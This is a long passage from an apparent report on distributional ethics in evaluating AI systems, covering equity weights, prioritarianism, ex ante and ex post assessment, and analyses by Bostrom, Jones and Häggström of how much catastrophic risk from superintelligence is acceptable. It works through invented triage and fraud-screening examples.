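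Viscusi's broader objection is that agencies already favour poorer people when they value risks to life. Viscusi (2025), in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, reports that the average value agencies use is 1.9 times what workers at the 10th percentile of income would pay for their own safety, and 1.4 times at the 25th percentile, assuming an income elasticity of 1. This is a good reason not to weight lives again, but it doesn't apply to honest claimants in fraud screening, who lose money and would benefit from a weight only if it applied to money.

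### Counting years of life

So far each death has counted the same, whatever the victim's age. An assessor can instead count the years of life gained or lost. If the 30 people saved by the triage system would each live another 20 years, the system gains 600 years. If the 20 people it kills would each have lived another 30 years, it also loses 600 and breaks even. The system fails on this measure if the victims had, on average, more than one and a half times as many years left as the people it saves.

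Counting years of life lost can disadvantage disabled people. Some of the callers may be hard to understand because of an illness that also shortens their lives, so their deaths would count as fewer years lost and the system would look safer. In its guidance, OMB told agencies to avoid this by using the average life expectancy for a person's age group.

### Weighting health by lifetime health

Health economists use distributional cost-effectiveness analysis to give more weight to disadvantaged people. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less. The analyst estimates how many of these years each social group gains from a treatment, then subtracts the years that group loses because the money is no longer available for other care. If poorer patients rely more on the services that lose funding, a treatment that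 helps everyone equally can still widen the health gap between rich and poor.

The next step is to compare each group's expected lifetime health, meaning the quality-adjusted years that a member can expect from birth to death. A common formula has the same form as the equity weight, with lifetime health in place of income:

weight = (average lifetime health ÷ group's lifetime health) ^ inequality aversion

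Inequality aversion measures how much total health a decision maker would give up to make its distribution more equal. When it is zero, a healthy year counts the same whoever gains it. Researchers estimate it by asking people to choose between programmes that produce more health in total and programmes that do more for the least healthy. The estimates vary widely.

Suppose the badly understood callers have a lifetime expectation of 62 healthy years, the people who gain from the triage system have one of 70, and each death takes away the same number of healthy years in both groups. With an inequality aversion of 1, a year lost by a caller counts 1.13 times as much as a year gained by someone in the other group, and the system passes. At about 3.3, it counts 1.5 times as much, and the weighted losses equal the gains. At 5, it counts 1.83 times as much, and the system fails.

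This method does not value health in money, so the assessor does not have to decide how the value of a life varies with income. The method can also give extra weight to people who are not poor but have been ill for most of their lives, provided the assessor treats them as a separate group.

### What NICE does

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the National Health Service in England should fund. Since 2022 it has given extra weight to gains for people with severe conditions. It multiplies the gain by 1.7 if patients on current treatment would lose at least 18 quality-adjusted life years to the condition, or at least 95% of those they would have had without it. The multiplier is 1.2 for smaller losses of at least 12 years or 85%.

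These weights depend on how much future health the illness takes away, not on the patient's income or past health. A 50-year-old who dies because an ambulance came late would typically lose more than 18 healthy years, whichever group the caller belonged to. Applying the 1.7 weight to both the deaths the triage system prevents and those it causes would therefore not change the verdict on it.

NICE handles inequality between social groups mainly by judgement. Its committees consider evidence on health inequalities alongside a treatment's cost-effectiveness and do not multiply health gains by a fixed inequality weight. In May 2025 NICE updated its methods to explain how companies can submit this evidence, including distributional cost-effectiveness analysis.

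None of the studies discussed here applies distributional cost-effectiveness analysis to a medical AI system. An ambulance service trying this could link callers' addresses to official figures on life expectancy by neighbourhood. Those figures would miss much of the inequality, because people with a strong accent or a speech disability live in rich and poor neighbourhoods alike. The service would need to record which calls the system misunderstood and what happened to those patients.

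## Giving priority to the worse off

Equity weights favour poorer people because money does them more good. Prioritarianism gives another reason to favour them, which is that they are worse off. This reason would remain even if a dollar did everyone the same amount of good.

The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Priority View in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* and stated it as follows: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." The lecture begins with Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with one healthy child and one child with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish.

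| | Healthy child's wellbeing | Disabled child's wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

Each unit stands for a roughly equal benefit, whichever child receives it. A utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total wellbeing, chooses the suburb. Choosing the city gives the disabled child one more unit and the healthy child five fewer, so a parent's reason for choosing it cannot be that the disabled child gains more than the healthy child loses.

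Money usually does more good for poorer people, but not always. A claimant with severe depression, for instance, might benefit less from an extra $1,500 than a cheerful taxpayer would. In that case a utilitarian would give the money to the taxpayer, even though the taxpayer is already better off. The Priority View still gives more weight to each unit of wellbeing that goes to the claimant, because that weighting is a moral claim and does not depend on how much each person benefits from money.

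Prioritarians care about how badly off someone is, regardless of how well off others are. Parfit compares this to people high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe whether or not anyone lives below them. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that a disaster that made the rich as poor as everyone else would be an improvement in one way. Prioritarians don't have to accept this, because the disaster helps nobody.

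### Turning the view into a calculation

The Priority View does not specify how much priority to give the worse off. In *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler sets out a method that requires the assessor to choose. The assessor estimates every affected person's lifetime wellbeing under each policy, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. The assessor then applies a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, to each number and adds up the results. The policy with the highest sum is best. This is a prioritarian social welfare function, and without the concave function it would be utilitarian.

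The square root is a simple concave function. Raising someone's wellbeing from 9 to 16 adds 1 to its square root, and so does raising it from 16 to 25, so seven units for the worse-off person count as much as nine for the better-off one. A common family of such functions, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, has a single parameter that sets how strong the priority is. A small gain to someone with wellbeing *w* gets a weight of 1 ÷ *w*^strength. A strength of 0 is utilitarian, 0.5 gives the square root and 1 gives the natural logarithm. If we take Nagel's numbers literally, moving to the city is better only if the strength is above about 1.9, so someone can accept the Priority View and still move to the suburb.

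To apply the method to fraud screening, suppose that this year's income is a proxy for lifetime wellbeing, that wellbeing is ln(income ÷ 1,000), and that the concave function is also the natural logarithm. An extra dollar then adds wellbeing in inverse proportion to income (an elasticity of 1), and the prioritarian weight is inversely proportional to wellbeing. The table shows both weights relative to a person on the national median income.

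| | Taxpayer | Median person | Claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $60,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Wellbeing | 4.09 | 3.69 | 3.00 |
| Equity weight (elasticity 1) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Prioritarian weight | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Combined weight | 0.60 | 1.00 | 2.46 |

Fraud screening fails, with a net loss of $249m. With an elasticity of 1.3, the equity weights are 0.59 and 2.46, and the net loss is $251m. A published weight of 2.46 therefore does not show which moral view led to it. An official could arrive at it by believing that money loses its value quickly as income rises and that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, or that money loses its value more slowly and that poorer people's wellbeing counts for more.

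The two officials would disagree about a non-monetary benefit. If a clinic could give one extra unit of wellbeing to either a claimant or a taxpayer, the first official would be indifferent and the second would choose the claimant. They would also disagree about how much weight to give destitute people. At an income of $2,000, the combined weight is 106, compared with 49 for an equity weight with an elasticity of 1.3.

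An assessor who adds a prioritarian weight to an equity weight may count priority for the worse off twice, because the elasticity used in the equity weight may already include some such priority if it was inferred from tax schedules. Double counting is less likely if the elasticity was inferred from people's own saving or insurance.

Utilitarians compare only differences in wellbeing, so they do not need to know where zero is. With the logarithm, however, the prioritarian weight depends on how far a person is above zero, and the example put zero at an income of $1,000 without argument. Moving it to $5,000 raises the claimants' combined weight to 3.00, lowers the taxpayers' to 0.56 and increases the net loss to $338m. The verdict on fraud screening stays the same, but in a closer case it might change. Despite such difficulties, economists have used the method on real policies. A collection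 edited by Adler and Norheim applies it to taxation, health, risk regulation, education, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Judging prospects or results

When a system's effects are uncertain, the assessor has to decide when to apply the concave function. In the ex ante approach, the assessor applies it to each person's expected wellbeing, which is the probability-weighted average of their wellbeing across possible outcomes. In the ex post approach, the assessor applies it to each person's wellbeing in each possible outcome, adds up the results, and then averages over the outcomes. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, trace the conflict between these approaches to the combination of uncertainty with a preference for equality. Without uncertainty, or without that preference, the two approaches agree.

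Suppose 100 people each have a wellbeing of 100, anyone who dies has a wellbeing of 0, and the concave function is the square root.

| Option | Ex post score | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|
| One named person dies | 990 | 990 |
| One person dies, chosen by lottery | 990 | 995 |
| Nobody dies, but everyone drops to 98.5 | 992.5 | 992.5 |

In the first two options, the 99 survivors each score 10, for a total of 990. Before the lottery, though, each person has a 99% chance of keeping a wellbeing of 100, so their expected wellbeing is 99. The square root of 99 is 9.95, which makes the ex ante total about 995. The ex ante assessor prefers the lottery to the named victim, as many people would, because it gives everyone the same chance. The ex post assessor is indifferent because one person dies either way.

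The third option is a problem for both of them. The ex post assessor chooses it over the lottery, so everyone loses 1.5 for certain instead of 1 on average. If people judge their own prospects by expected wellbeing, all 100 would vote for the lottery and the assessor would overrule them. With the square root, the ex post assessor would accept a certain loss of up to 1.99 each to avoid the lottery.

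The ex ante assessor follows the vote and holds the lottery. But someone is certain to die, and whoever it is, the result will score 990, which the assessor's own ranking of results places below everyone being at 98.5. The assessor has knowingly chosen the option that is sure to turn out worse. The assessor also has a reason to discard the result of every draw and draw again, because once the lottery has picked a victim, that person's prospects are zero and the ex ante score has fallen to 990.

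Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, thinks the ex ante assessor's problem is the more serious one and defends the ex post reading. He relies on a maxim from the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve that you should choose what you know a fully informed adviser with your aims would recommend. An adviser who knew which name the lottery would pick would recommend that everyone drop to 98.5, whatever the name was, so you can know the recommendation without knowing the name. In Adler's view, the unanimous vote carries less weight because it exists only while nobody knows who will lose. Once the outcome is known, at least one person will be worse off under the lottery.

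This does not remove the drawback of the ex post reading, and no other formula can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) shows that any rule that favours moving wellbeing from better-off to worse-off people must sometimes either reject an option that gives everyone better prospects or choose one that is sure to end worse. One compromise replaces each outcome with the equal level of wellbeing that would be just as good, then averages those levels. For one death among the 100, that level is 98.01. The compromise is sure to favour an option that improves everyone's prospects only when everyone shares the same fate. Its ranking can also change with the wellbeing of people the decision cannot affect, such as those who died centuries ago.

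The clash with unanimous preferences depends on people judging risks to themselves by expected wellbeing, and some people are more cautious than that. If each of the 100 disliked risks to their own wellbeing in the way the square root describes, each would rather lose 1.5 for certain than face a 1% chance of death, and the ex post assessor would be giving them what they want. Whether people's caution matches the function an official has chosen is partly an empirical question, and a match would be surprising.

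For fraud screening, the size of the harm depends on whether it is measured ex post or ex ante. Suppose all the errors fall on 10,000 of the 2 million honest claimants, each of whom drops from $20,000 to $5,000. With the two logarithms, the ex post loss is equivalent to $917m for people on the median income. The ex ante loss is $684m, because each honest claimant had only a 1 in 200 chance of being affected. The taxpayers' gain is worth about $120m, so the system fails on both readings. But if the agency's own data could show in advance which 10,000 the system would flag, their prospects would be as bad as their results, and the ex ante loss would also be $917m. An agency could therefore make the ex ante harm look smaller by not investigating who is likely to suffer it.

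### Utilitarian and egalitarian objections

Utilitarians use the clash as an argument for their rule. By total wellbeing, the lottery scores 9,900 and the certain loss of 1.5 each scores 9,850, so the utilitarian agrees with all 100 voters and also chooses the better result whoever dies. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, given standard assumptions about rational choice, only a utilitarian ranking of outcomes can always do both. Prioritarians reply that utilitarians avoid the clash by ignoring distribution. A certain loss of one unit for each of 100 people also scores 9,900, so a utilitarian would be indifferent between that and killing one of them.

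The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is a separate view. If an assessor applies a concave function to wellbeing and adds up the results, someone else can call the transformed numbers the true measure of wellbeing, which makes the prioritarian a utilitarian with a different scale. The two officials who arrived at 2.46 by different routes show why the objection has some force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reply that an account of wellbeing has to be plausible on its own, before anyone decides how to distribute it. If a headache is as bad for a miserable person as for a happy one, the scale should count the two headaches equally, even if curing the miserable person's matters more. This reply depends on having a good independent measure of wellbeing, and economists still disagree even about how the value of money falls with income.

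Egalitarians have a different objection to the priority view. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve imagine a person, whom the encyclopedia calls Anandi, who is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and must choose a treatment before learning which it will be.

| | If the impairment is severe | If it is slight | Expected wellbeing | Ex post score (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
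| Treatment for the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| Treatment for the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.29 |

Thinking only of her own good, Anandi would choose the treatment for the slight impairment, but an ex post prioritarian doctor would give her the treatment for the worse one. Nobody else is affected, so fairness between people is not at issue. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that the Priority View treats one person's possible futures as if they were different people with competing claims. They argue that if two people had the impairments, the worse-off person could object to treating the other instead, an objection Anandi cannot make against herself.

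Some prioritarians answer that their rule applies only to conflicts between people, and that Anandi should decide for herself. Others accept the verdict and say it is more urgent to help her in the possible future where she is worse off. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit later proposed a principle that combines the ex ante and ex post readings. The first answer fits the triage and fraud examples best, because in both some people gain at others' expense.

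Larry Temkin, another egalitarian, thinks that comparisons with others matter. He imagines space travellers who can steer a mineral-rich asteroid towards a planet. He thinks they should sacrifice more to do so if the planet's inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe than if the same inhabitants, at the same level of wellbeing, are better off than everyone else. A prioritarian values the benefit equally in both cases because the inhabitants' own wellbeing is the same, but can still regret in the second case that the asteroid cannot reach somebody worse off.

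### Who counts as worse off

All these calculations assume that the assessor knows who is worse off. Parfit distinguishes people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off at the time, and people with more urgent needs. A disabled person's need for a wheelchair may be more urgent than any need of a poorer, able-bodied person, even if the disabled person has had the better life. Someone who puts urgent needs first would relieve a rich patient's pain before paying for poor families' seaside holidays, even if the holidays did more good. Parfit does not think this absurd but sets it aside as a different view.

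Income is the easiest measure to obtain, but one year's income can be a poor guide to how well off someone is over a lifetime. If the typical claimant has lost a well-paid job but has been as well off as the median person over a lifetime, the prioritarian weight falls from 1.23 to 1, the combined weight is 2.00, and the net loss from fraud screening falls from $249m to $180m. In the triage example, an income measure would not identify a prosperous caller with a speech impairment as worse off.

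A measure based on **health** would count some of those callers as worse off, if their speech is hard to understand because of a stroke or a lifelong condition, but not a healthy caller with a strong accent.

Age matters because Adler measures wellbeing over a lifetime, so someone who dies young is among the worst off. Suppose each year of life adds one unit of wellbeing, and the social value of a life is the square root of its total wellbeing. A person who dies at 20 instead of 80 loses three times as many years as someone who dies at 60 instead of 80, but the loss counts 3.7 times as much. An assessor who considered only people's current wellbeing would not have this reason to favour the young, and might favour a frail 75-year-old over a healthy student.

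**Exposure to the harm itself** can also make someone worse off, but counting it gives little protection to the 100,000 callers whom the triage system understands badly, though it seems the most natural way to protect them. Take wellbeing as 100 for the living and 0 for the dead, use the square root again, and suppose everyone's existing risk of death is small. Ex ante, each expected death counts for about 5 points, so the 30 deaths prevented gain 150 and the 20 deaths caused lose 100. The callers' extra risk of 1 in 5,000 lowers their expected wellbeing only from 100 to 99.98, so they gain almost no priority. On these figures, the system would fail only if the 20 deaths fell on about 22 people, each with almost a 90% chance of dying. Ex post, each death counts for 10 points, and the system passes by 300 to 200.

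Giving priority to the worse off therefore protects the callers mainly if they were already badly off. An assessor who objects to deaths being concentrated in one group would have to make that a separate aim. *Dispersive Equity and Social Risk*, a management science paper, treats the distribution of deaths across groups as one kind of fairness, alongside fairness in individuals' risks and in the eventual outcome.

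### Welfare functions in algorithm design

Computer scientists have tried to build such functions into the training of automated decision systems. In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) criticised the usual fairness measures for rewarding equality alone. They compared two models that each affect five people. The first gives everyone a benefit of 0.8, and the second gives benefits of 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first scores better on a measure of inequality, although four people gain noticeably under the second and the fifth loses less than 3%. The second scores better on the sum of the square roots of the benefits, with 4.98 against 4.47.

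Heidari and colleagues' method trains a model to make as few errors as possible while keeping the average of a concave function of people's benefits above a chosen floor. The problem's mathematical form lets standard software solve it exactly. In their experiments, accuracy fell as they raised the floor or made the function more concave. Raising the floor also narrowed gaps in error rates between social groups, but its effects on other fairness measures were mixed. The researchers justify the function by asking which model a cautious person would choose without knowing whose place they would take, so the same formula again has more than one moral basis.

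In its basic form, the method measures a person's benefit by comparing the decision they received with the one they deserved. If a lender wrongly refuses two people, they get the same score even if one is rich and the other is destitute. To give priority to the worse off in Parfit's sense, an assessor would have to add information about how well off each applicant already is.

*Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (Leben, 2020) applies moral principles to the error rates of classifiers and takes the prioritarian principle to mean making the worst-off person as well off as possible. This principle is much more extreme than a concave sum. If the badly understood callers are the worst-off group, it rules out the triage system even if the system saves 30,000 others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats absolute priority as a rival to prioritarianism, and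 objects that it would prioritize preventing one person's headaches from getting slightly worse over curing thousands of slightly better-off people of a serious disease.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, extended the question from classifiers to AI systems in general. They distinguish a system that pursues its operator's goals from one that also considers everyone it affects, and use social welfare functions as the benchmark for the second. They think this ideal is unattainable in practice, so they settle for the comparisons between outcomes that a society can make.

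In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue that a designer who maximises accuracy has already chosen a social welfare function, one that values every correct prediction equally, whoever receives it. They propose making this choice explicit by multiplying each person's benefit by a weight that a policymaker sets.

For the fraud screener, the choice determines how likely fraud must be before the system flags a claim. Suppose stopping a fraudulent claim saves taxpayers $3,000, a wrongful flag costs an honest claimant $1,500, and the fraudster's loss does not count.

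| What the designer maximises | Flag a claim if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| Number of correct predictions | 50% |
| Unweighted dollars | 33% |
| Dollars with the combined weights (0.60 and 2.46) | 67% |

The weighted threshold is the probability of fraud at which the expected saving (0.60 × $3,000 × the chance of fraud) equals the expected harm (2.46 × $1,500 × the chance that the claim is honest). A policymaker can debate the weighting in public, whereas an engineer who trains for accuracy sets the threshold at 50% without anyone discussing it.

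Weights that depend only on who someone is cannot capture every concern about distribution. In *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, Mark Whitmeyer (2026) compares a coin toss that gives one of two groups everything with an equal split. If each group has a weight of one half, both options have a weighted total of one half, although a planner may well care that the coin toss leaves one group with nothing. Whitmeyer proves that, under a few conditions, a planner's single score for a risk of this kind must be an average over many sets of weights, each paired with its own attitude to risk. Applying a concave function to each group's result before adding them also distinguishes the two options. Adding the square roots, for example, gives 1 for the coin toss and 1.41 for the equal split.

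Researchers have done less of this work on language models. Rosenfeld and Xu report that most research on aligning these models with human preferences still trains them towards a single reward score, though some researchers now use several objectives to reflect differing values. They also report that research on what users themselves want and do has only recently begun.

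## Priority to the worse off and catastrophic risk from advanced AI

In both invented deployments, the harm falls on a small group. Superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every field, might instead kill everyone. Even then, someone with a few years left to live would lose less than a healthy 20-year-old, so giving priority to the worse off can change how large a risk of catastrophe seems acceptable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that this priority favours launching sooner.

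### The break-even risk

In a working paper, Bostrom counts only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch goes well, medicine improves until everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the probability of that is x, a launch gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 when x is below 97%.

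The general condition for launching now, compared with never launching, is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life in each case. Life expectancy at a constant death rate is one divided by that rate, so 40 years means a rate of 2.5% a year and 1,400 years means about 0.07%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 98.6%.

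The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. The break-even risk also falls if people care less about distant years. Bostrom's later models discount future years at 3% a year, which adds 3 percentage points to both death rates in the formula. This lowers the break-even risk to about 44%, even with the 1,400-year life expectancy.

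Remaining life expectancy averages 40 years but varies widely between people. If success adds 20 years, someone with 8 years left is choosing between 8 years for certain and a chance of 28, so their break-even risk is 1 − 8/28, or 71%.

| Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if success adds 20 years | Break-even risk if success gives 1,400 years | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year |
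|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 99.4% | None |
| 40 | 33% | 97.1% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 25% | 95.7% | 12.7 years |

The last column applies Bostrom's formula for the best launch date, without discounting, to a success that gives 1,400 years. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die of other causes first. If p is the initial risk and r the rate at which safety work reduces it (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year), the best delay is:

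(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the logarithm is zero or negative, it is best not to wait. The best delay for the average person is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen from 50% to about 19%. Someone whose life expectancy was 8 years at the start has only a 31% chance of still being alive then.

In Bostrom's fuller models, safety research speeds up once a complete system exists to study. The best policy in these models is often to move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before deployment.

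### Why priority might favour an earlier launch

People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if a launch of advanced AI goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. If a successful launch would add 20 years of life, a person with 40 years left breaks even at a 33% risk of catastrophe, or at 93% if their life would also become ten times better. Old and sick people are also less able to wait for a safer launch. Bostrom concludes that a planner who gives extra weight to the worse off should launch earlier than one who counts everyone's expected years equally.

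Bostrom points out that people in rich countries have more years left to live on average, even though poor countries have younger populations. The age difference makes this gap much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which is more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. This counts against the reply that poor people might prefer to wait because they have more years left.

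People also care about their families. A grandmother who would choose an early launch for herself may prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man may want an earlier launch for his parents. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out, but that giving the old extra weight would shift the balance slightly towards waiting, because the people they care about are mostly younger.

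### Four ways of counting lifespan

The argument for launching earlier depends on who counts as worse off, and lifespan complicates this. Bostrom considers four ways of counting lifespan. Suppose the only people affected are a 78-year-old with 8 years left and a 30-year-old with 60 left, and success would add 20 years to each life. In the table, each person's expected years are weighted in inverse proportion to the measure in the first column.

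| Measure of how well off someone is | Weight of the 78-year-old's years relative to the 30-year-old's | Break-even risk for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 1 | 37% |
| Years remaining | 7.5 | 59% |
| Years already lived | 0.38 | 31% |
| Total years, lived and remaining | 1.05 | 37% |
| "Full cup" of 70 years | 0 | 0% |

Counting years remaining supports Bostrom's conclusion, since the 78-year-old is then much worse off. Counting years already lived supports the opposite conclusion for that person, but it need not do so across a whole population, because the sick and the poor would still have reasons to want an early launch. Bostrom uses an example to reject counting years already lived. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks their claims are equally strong, which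 fits the measure based on total years.

In rich countries, judging who is worse off by total years of life slightly favours launching advanced AI earlier. If life expectancy keeps rising, people now around 80 will have the shortest total lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of further medical progress. In poor countries the effect is unclear, partly because many infants die.

The "full cup" view reverses the result because it treats dying before about 70 as a misfortune but gives little value to later years. In the example, the 78-year-old has nothing left to gain and the 30-year-old would reach 70 anyway, so a launch only endangers the younger person's next 40 years. Bostrom's version is less absolute, because a launch could still improve people's quality of life, but he accepts that the best launch date would be significantly later.

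He rejects the full-cup view because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch is supposed to remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that old people value their lives highly, but it does not settle whether their claim to more years is as strong as that of someone who may die at 30.

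Priority to the worse off can favour caution even when total years are the measure. Bostrom ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence. An assessor who follows Adler's ex post approach instead looks at how each life turns out, so the worst life in the example is that of the 30-year-old who dies in a failed launch. Valuing each life at the square root of its total years lowers the pair's break-even risk from 37% to 31%.

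### Who would get the longer lives

In these calculations, everyone receives the benefits of success. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country and participants in a successful launch might gain more than others, but leaves this out of his analysis. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. The average life expectancy of 8 billion people would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the break-even risk would be roughly 1 in 78,000.

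An average can mislead even in a less extreme case. Suppose that after a successful launch, a tenth of the population would live for 1,400 years and everyone else would still have 40. The average would be 176 years, so launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would face the risk of death and gain nothing.

Giving priority to the worse off then lowers the acceptable risk. If the assessor adds up the square roots of each person's expected years instead of the years themselves, the break-even risk in this example falls from 77% to 55%. Bostrom's prioritarian argument therefore depends on the old, sick and poor sharing in the benefits. If they would have to wait decades for treatments that rich people could buy at once, many would die before getting them, and the case for hurrying on their behalf would be much weaker.

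Another commenter objected that some outcomes are worse than death. For example, a few people might control a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else permanently. Bostrom's simple model doesn't include this outcome, and people with little power would probably be the most exposed to it.

### Objections to the 97% figure

In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom lets x stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. A forum commenter pointed out that, in the simple model, killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years then scores the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the first option abhorrent. But the commenter argued that anyone who cares even a little about humanity's future should think the second is worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild and have descendants.

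Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only that life expectancy rises under the stated assumptions, not that the risk is acceptable, and that the simple model leaves out distribution and the falling value of extra years. He added that killing part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal results. This answers anyone who reads the 97% as a recommendation, but critics still have some reason to complain, because the paper's abstract concludes that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

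The largest omission is future people, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work on extinction. He defends leaving them out as a way to study one part of a complicated moral question, and he does not claim that only existing people matter. One critic on the forum replied that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. A commenter on the other side argued that if every possible future person counts fully, the billions alive today matter almost nothing by comparison.

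A moderate concern for future people is enough to change when it is best to launch advanced AI. One commenter reran Bostrom's first timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%, and each person still expects about 1,000 years of life.

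### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) starts from income instead of lifespan. In his simple model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Initially, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption to the average American. That ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar adds less to their wellbeing while survival is worth more to them. Society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

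The stopping point depends on the elasticity that sets equity weights. At an elasticity of 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At an elasticity of 2, society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit falls from 10 to 5, which is below the starting ratio of 6, so society should not use the AI at all.

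In Jones's second model, launching AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and success may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking when AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The row for 1.3, the elasticity the UK uses for equity weights, is calculated with Jones's formula.

| Elasticity | Highest risk if only growth improves | Highest risk if the death rate also halves |
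|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 1.3 | 15% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% |

At an elasticity of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 7%, because extra money soon adds almost nothing to wellbeing. Longer lives do not lose their value in this way, so Bostrom's high figures depend mainly on the promise of longer life.

Jones also finds that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI. In the simple model, with an elasticity of 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2%, the average American would refuse to use the AI. For someone who consumes half as much, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption, so that person would want to use the AI for about five years, with a 10% chance of extinction overall. This supports Bostrom's view that the worse off would choose more risk, but only if AI raises their consumption as quickly as everyone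 else's.

Unlike Bostrom, Jones includes people born later, but this does not always make the model more cautious. At an elasticity of 2, with infinite consumption and an unchanged death rate, giving more weight to the future lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7% to 3%. If the death rate also halves, giving more weight to the future raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer. Jones notes that, in the model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As in the dispute over Bostrom's footnote, someone who thinks extinction is worse would accept less risk.

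In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the cases he models, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing.

### Consent to a risk imposed on everyone

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and one patient's refusal does not stop others from having the operation, whereas nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and lets a social planner decide. Bostrom answered that working out the trade-offs can inform the choice regardless of who should make it.

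In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. Häggström guesses, without survey data, that most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. This raises a problem for any model based on life expectancy. People may care about their children, about humanity's survival or about keeping the life they know, and an analyst who overrides those preferences for their own good is being paternalistic. In an earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver has to ask the passengers, who would refuse.

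Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could organise such a vote, and governments that speak for their citizens may not represent them well.

Opinion polls are the nearest substitute. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The poll counts against launching at the risks in Bostrom's tables, but Americans are a small part of the population at risk, and respondents were not asked to weigh a specific chance of death against a specific chance of a longer life.

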